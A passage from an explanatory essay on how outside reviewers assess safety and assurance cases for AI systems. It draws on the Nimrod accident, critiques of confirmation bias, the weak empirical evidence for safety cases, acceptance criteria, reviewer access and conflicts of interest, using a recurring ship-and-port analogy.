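She wouldn't have needed to read the whole log to find an open hazard. With 40% of the hazards open, ten entries picked at random from a long log would have included at least one open hazard more than 99% of the time.

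But she would have needed to see the log itself. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the misleading impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. Haddon-Cave (2017) says in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

A reviewer in 2004 couldn't have known that H73 would be the open hazard that killed people, but she could have refused approval until somebody had dealt with every hazard that might destroy the aircraft.

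Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases", to remind their writers to manage risk and not assume safety. He also wanted the people who fly and maintain the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. After his review, the ministry set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts this among the review's most significant outcomes.

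### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Some critics object to the safety case itself. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the STPA handbook, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe are likely to notice evidence that it is and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't.

In a later mailing-list discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), Leveson argues that a required process avoids this confirmation bias because people who follow it don't choose what to tell the regulator. Another message in the discussion quotes her as saying that reviewers suffer from the same bias as the authors, and that regulators would need more expertise than is practical to evaluate each argument individually. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience.

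She is right that reviewers aren't immune to bias. Someone who has just read 200 pages in favour of a ship has seen only one side. But a required process doesn't prevent bias either, since people can tick boxes while assuming the answer, as they did with the Nimrod. Detailed rules also need a long record of past failures, which new AI systems don't have.

Bloomfield and Rushby agree that confirmation bias is a natural concern. They consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that such reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They therefore want the team to search for defeaters throughout development and document the search, much as safety engineers keep a hazard log.

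*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) proposes another answer: building the argument on earlier hazard analyses. The analysts were trying to show that hazards exist, so they had less reason to favour evidence of safety. This helps only if somebody acts on the hazards they find. The Nimrod was lost even though its hazard log contained the fatal hazard.

Complaints about safety paperwork predate the Nimrod accident. Haddon-Cave cites evidence from the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments for safety and little of it making the system safe.

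Haddon-Cave still says safety cases are invaluable when people use them properly. He recommends a list of traps to avoid by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York. A reviewer can easily spot two of them. The apologetic safety case has the form "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". The illusion of pictures occurs when a large coloured diagram makes people overconfident.

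The port's reviewer can also ask what has changed on the ship because of the assurance case. The owner might point to the order to slow down in fog. If nothing has changed, either the ship was already excellent or the team wrote the case to justify the ship as it was.

### Whether assurance cases reduce harm

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, concluded that empirical evidence for the value of safety cases was weak. They work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the modern method, so they had little reason to understate its success. The main earlier study, for NASA, relied on published literature and interviews. They described reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

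Accident rates don't settle whether safety cases make industries safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. The consultant Peter Wilkinson disputes this in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Even if she is right, safety cases may not be the cause, because regulators may require them mainly in industries that were already dangerous.

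Habli and colleagues outline a better study, which would compare three ways to assure aircraft software:

- a structured safety case
- a detailed hazard log
- the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C requires

Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to see whether engineers understood the software's dangers better. They would then count software-related safety events over five years of operation. The study would also cover different kinds of system, because a clearer argument might add little for conventional wheel brakes but a lot for an aircraft that taxis by itself. Habli and colleagues admit that the study would be expensive and that companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system twice. They think case studies inside real projects are more practical.

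Such studies have to be very large because accidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that ships without an assurance case have one collision per 100 years of service, and that having a case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 470 ships with a case and 470 without one for ten years. If they counted near misses instead, and these were 100 times as common, about 47 ships in each group for one year would be enough, but they would also have to show that fewer near misses mean fewer collisions. In either study, owners who choose to write assurance cases may be more careful anyway, so the researchers would need to choose at random which ships get a case, or find a good way to adjust for this.

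An experiment on reviewers would be easier. Researchers could plant 20 faults in an assurance case, give it to two groups of reviewers, and have only one group use the seven questions. They would count the planted faults each group found and the false complaints it made. This would test the review procedure, but not whether better reviews prevent accidents.

The DeepMind review shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in about four person-months. It doesn't show how much the method helped, because no second team reviewed the case without it. The reviewers first read the case individually and noted their concerns, before applying any structure. Future teams could publish those first lists beside the final one, so readers could see which faults the reviewers found only in the later steps.

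DNV's combined approach is no better supported, since its published examples have no comparison group and don't measure harm.

### What counts as acceptable

ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI, discussed assurance cases for autonomous machinery with industry, accident insurers and people who write standards. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, report that nobody had objective criteria for accepting a case. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict, but the framework examined in the paper defined how to assess a case but not when to accept it.

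Adler and Klaes explain that the graded levels in older safety standards don't solve this problem for machine learning. At the strictest level, a function may fail between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 times it is needed. Even after developers have applied many of the usual measures, models for common classification tasks typically get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, which is at least ten times the permitted rate.

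The project also found that reviewers need deep expertise in both safety and data science. Specialists in either field were in short supply, and people with a strong background in both were extremely rare. Suppliers' trade secrets also made review harder. A supplier can hide the contents of its module, but then outsiders with different knowledge can't examine them for counterarguments.

Adler and Klaes recommended setting up places to try the approach on real machines, supporting the writing of standards, and bringing the cultures of AI and safety research closer together.

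ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles that was under development in 2022, came out in 2024. Reviewers can also use the four tests from Hafver and colleagues, ETSI's specification and the procedure from Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, but with all of these, someone still has to judge what counts as a pass. In techUK's *Why AI assurance will continue to fail*, the company Synoptix lists knowing when one has done enough as one of the field's main problems.

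Two competent reviewers could therefore still disagree about the ship. The port authority can reduce the harm this causes by having both give reasons that the owner can answer. A reviewer can also give conditional approval. If the evidence is good for clear weather and poor for fog, she can approve the ship for clear weather and list what the owner must show before it may enter in fog.

### Skills, access and money

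The UK government wants many more outside reviewers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Firms that review other companies' systems are a relatively small part of that market. The department thinks the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fall, or growth of about 30% a year. If people who understand both safety and machine learning remain rare, such rapid growth could easily lower the quality of reviews.

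Standards for auditors may help. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. But such a certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, so the port authority would still need someone to judge whether the ship's crew will notice a kayak.

Even a skilled reviewer can't do much without access to the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues worked mainly from public documents and didn't see DeepMind's full hazard analysis, if there was one. They accept that developers must keep some evidence confidential, but want developers to say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

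Reviewers sometimes have to trade independence for access. The Z-Inspection team in Copenhagen refused a confidentiality agreement and couldn't examine the model. METR accepted one and got information from OpenAI, but needed OpenAI's approval for what it published.

Money can also affect a reviewer's judgement, even if nobody asks her for a favour. Suppose the ship's owner pays her $50,000 a year and would replace her if she refused approval. If she expects five more years of work, a refusal will cost her $250,000. An approval will cost her nothing unless there is an accident and somebody traces it to her review. (The sums are illustrative.)

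Having the customer pay instead of the manufacturer doesn't always solve this. QinetiQ was advising the ministry, not the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and still approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it. An adviser independent of the manufacturer can still be reluctant to disappoint a customer who wants the job finished.

The port authority could reduce the conflict in several ways:

- It chooses the reviewer, even if the owner pays.
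- The owner pays the full fee in advance, and the fee is the same for a refusal as for an approval.
- The reviewer can't sell the owner repairs for the faults she finds.
- The authority receives every report directly, so the owner can't hide a refusal and hire someone more lenient.

The authority can also require the owner to let the reviewer examine the model, read the hazard log and talk to the crew, and can refuse the ship entry in fog until the owner does.
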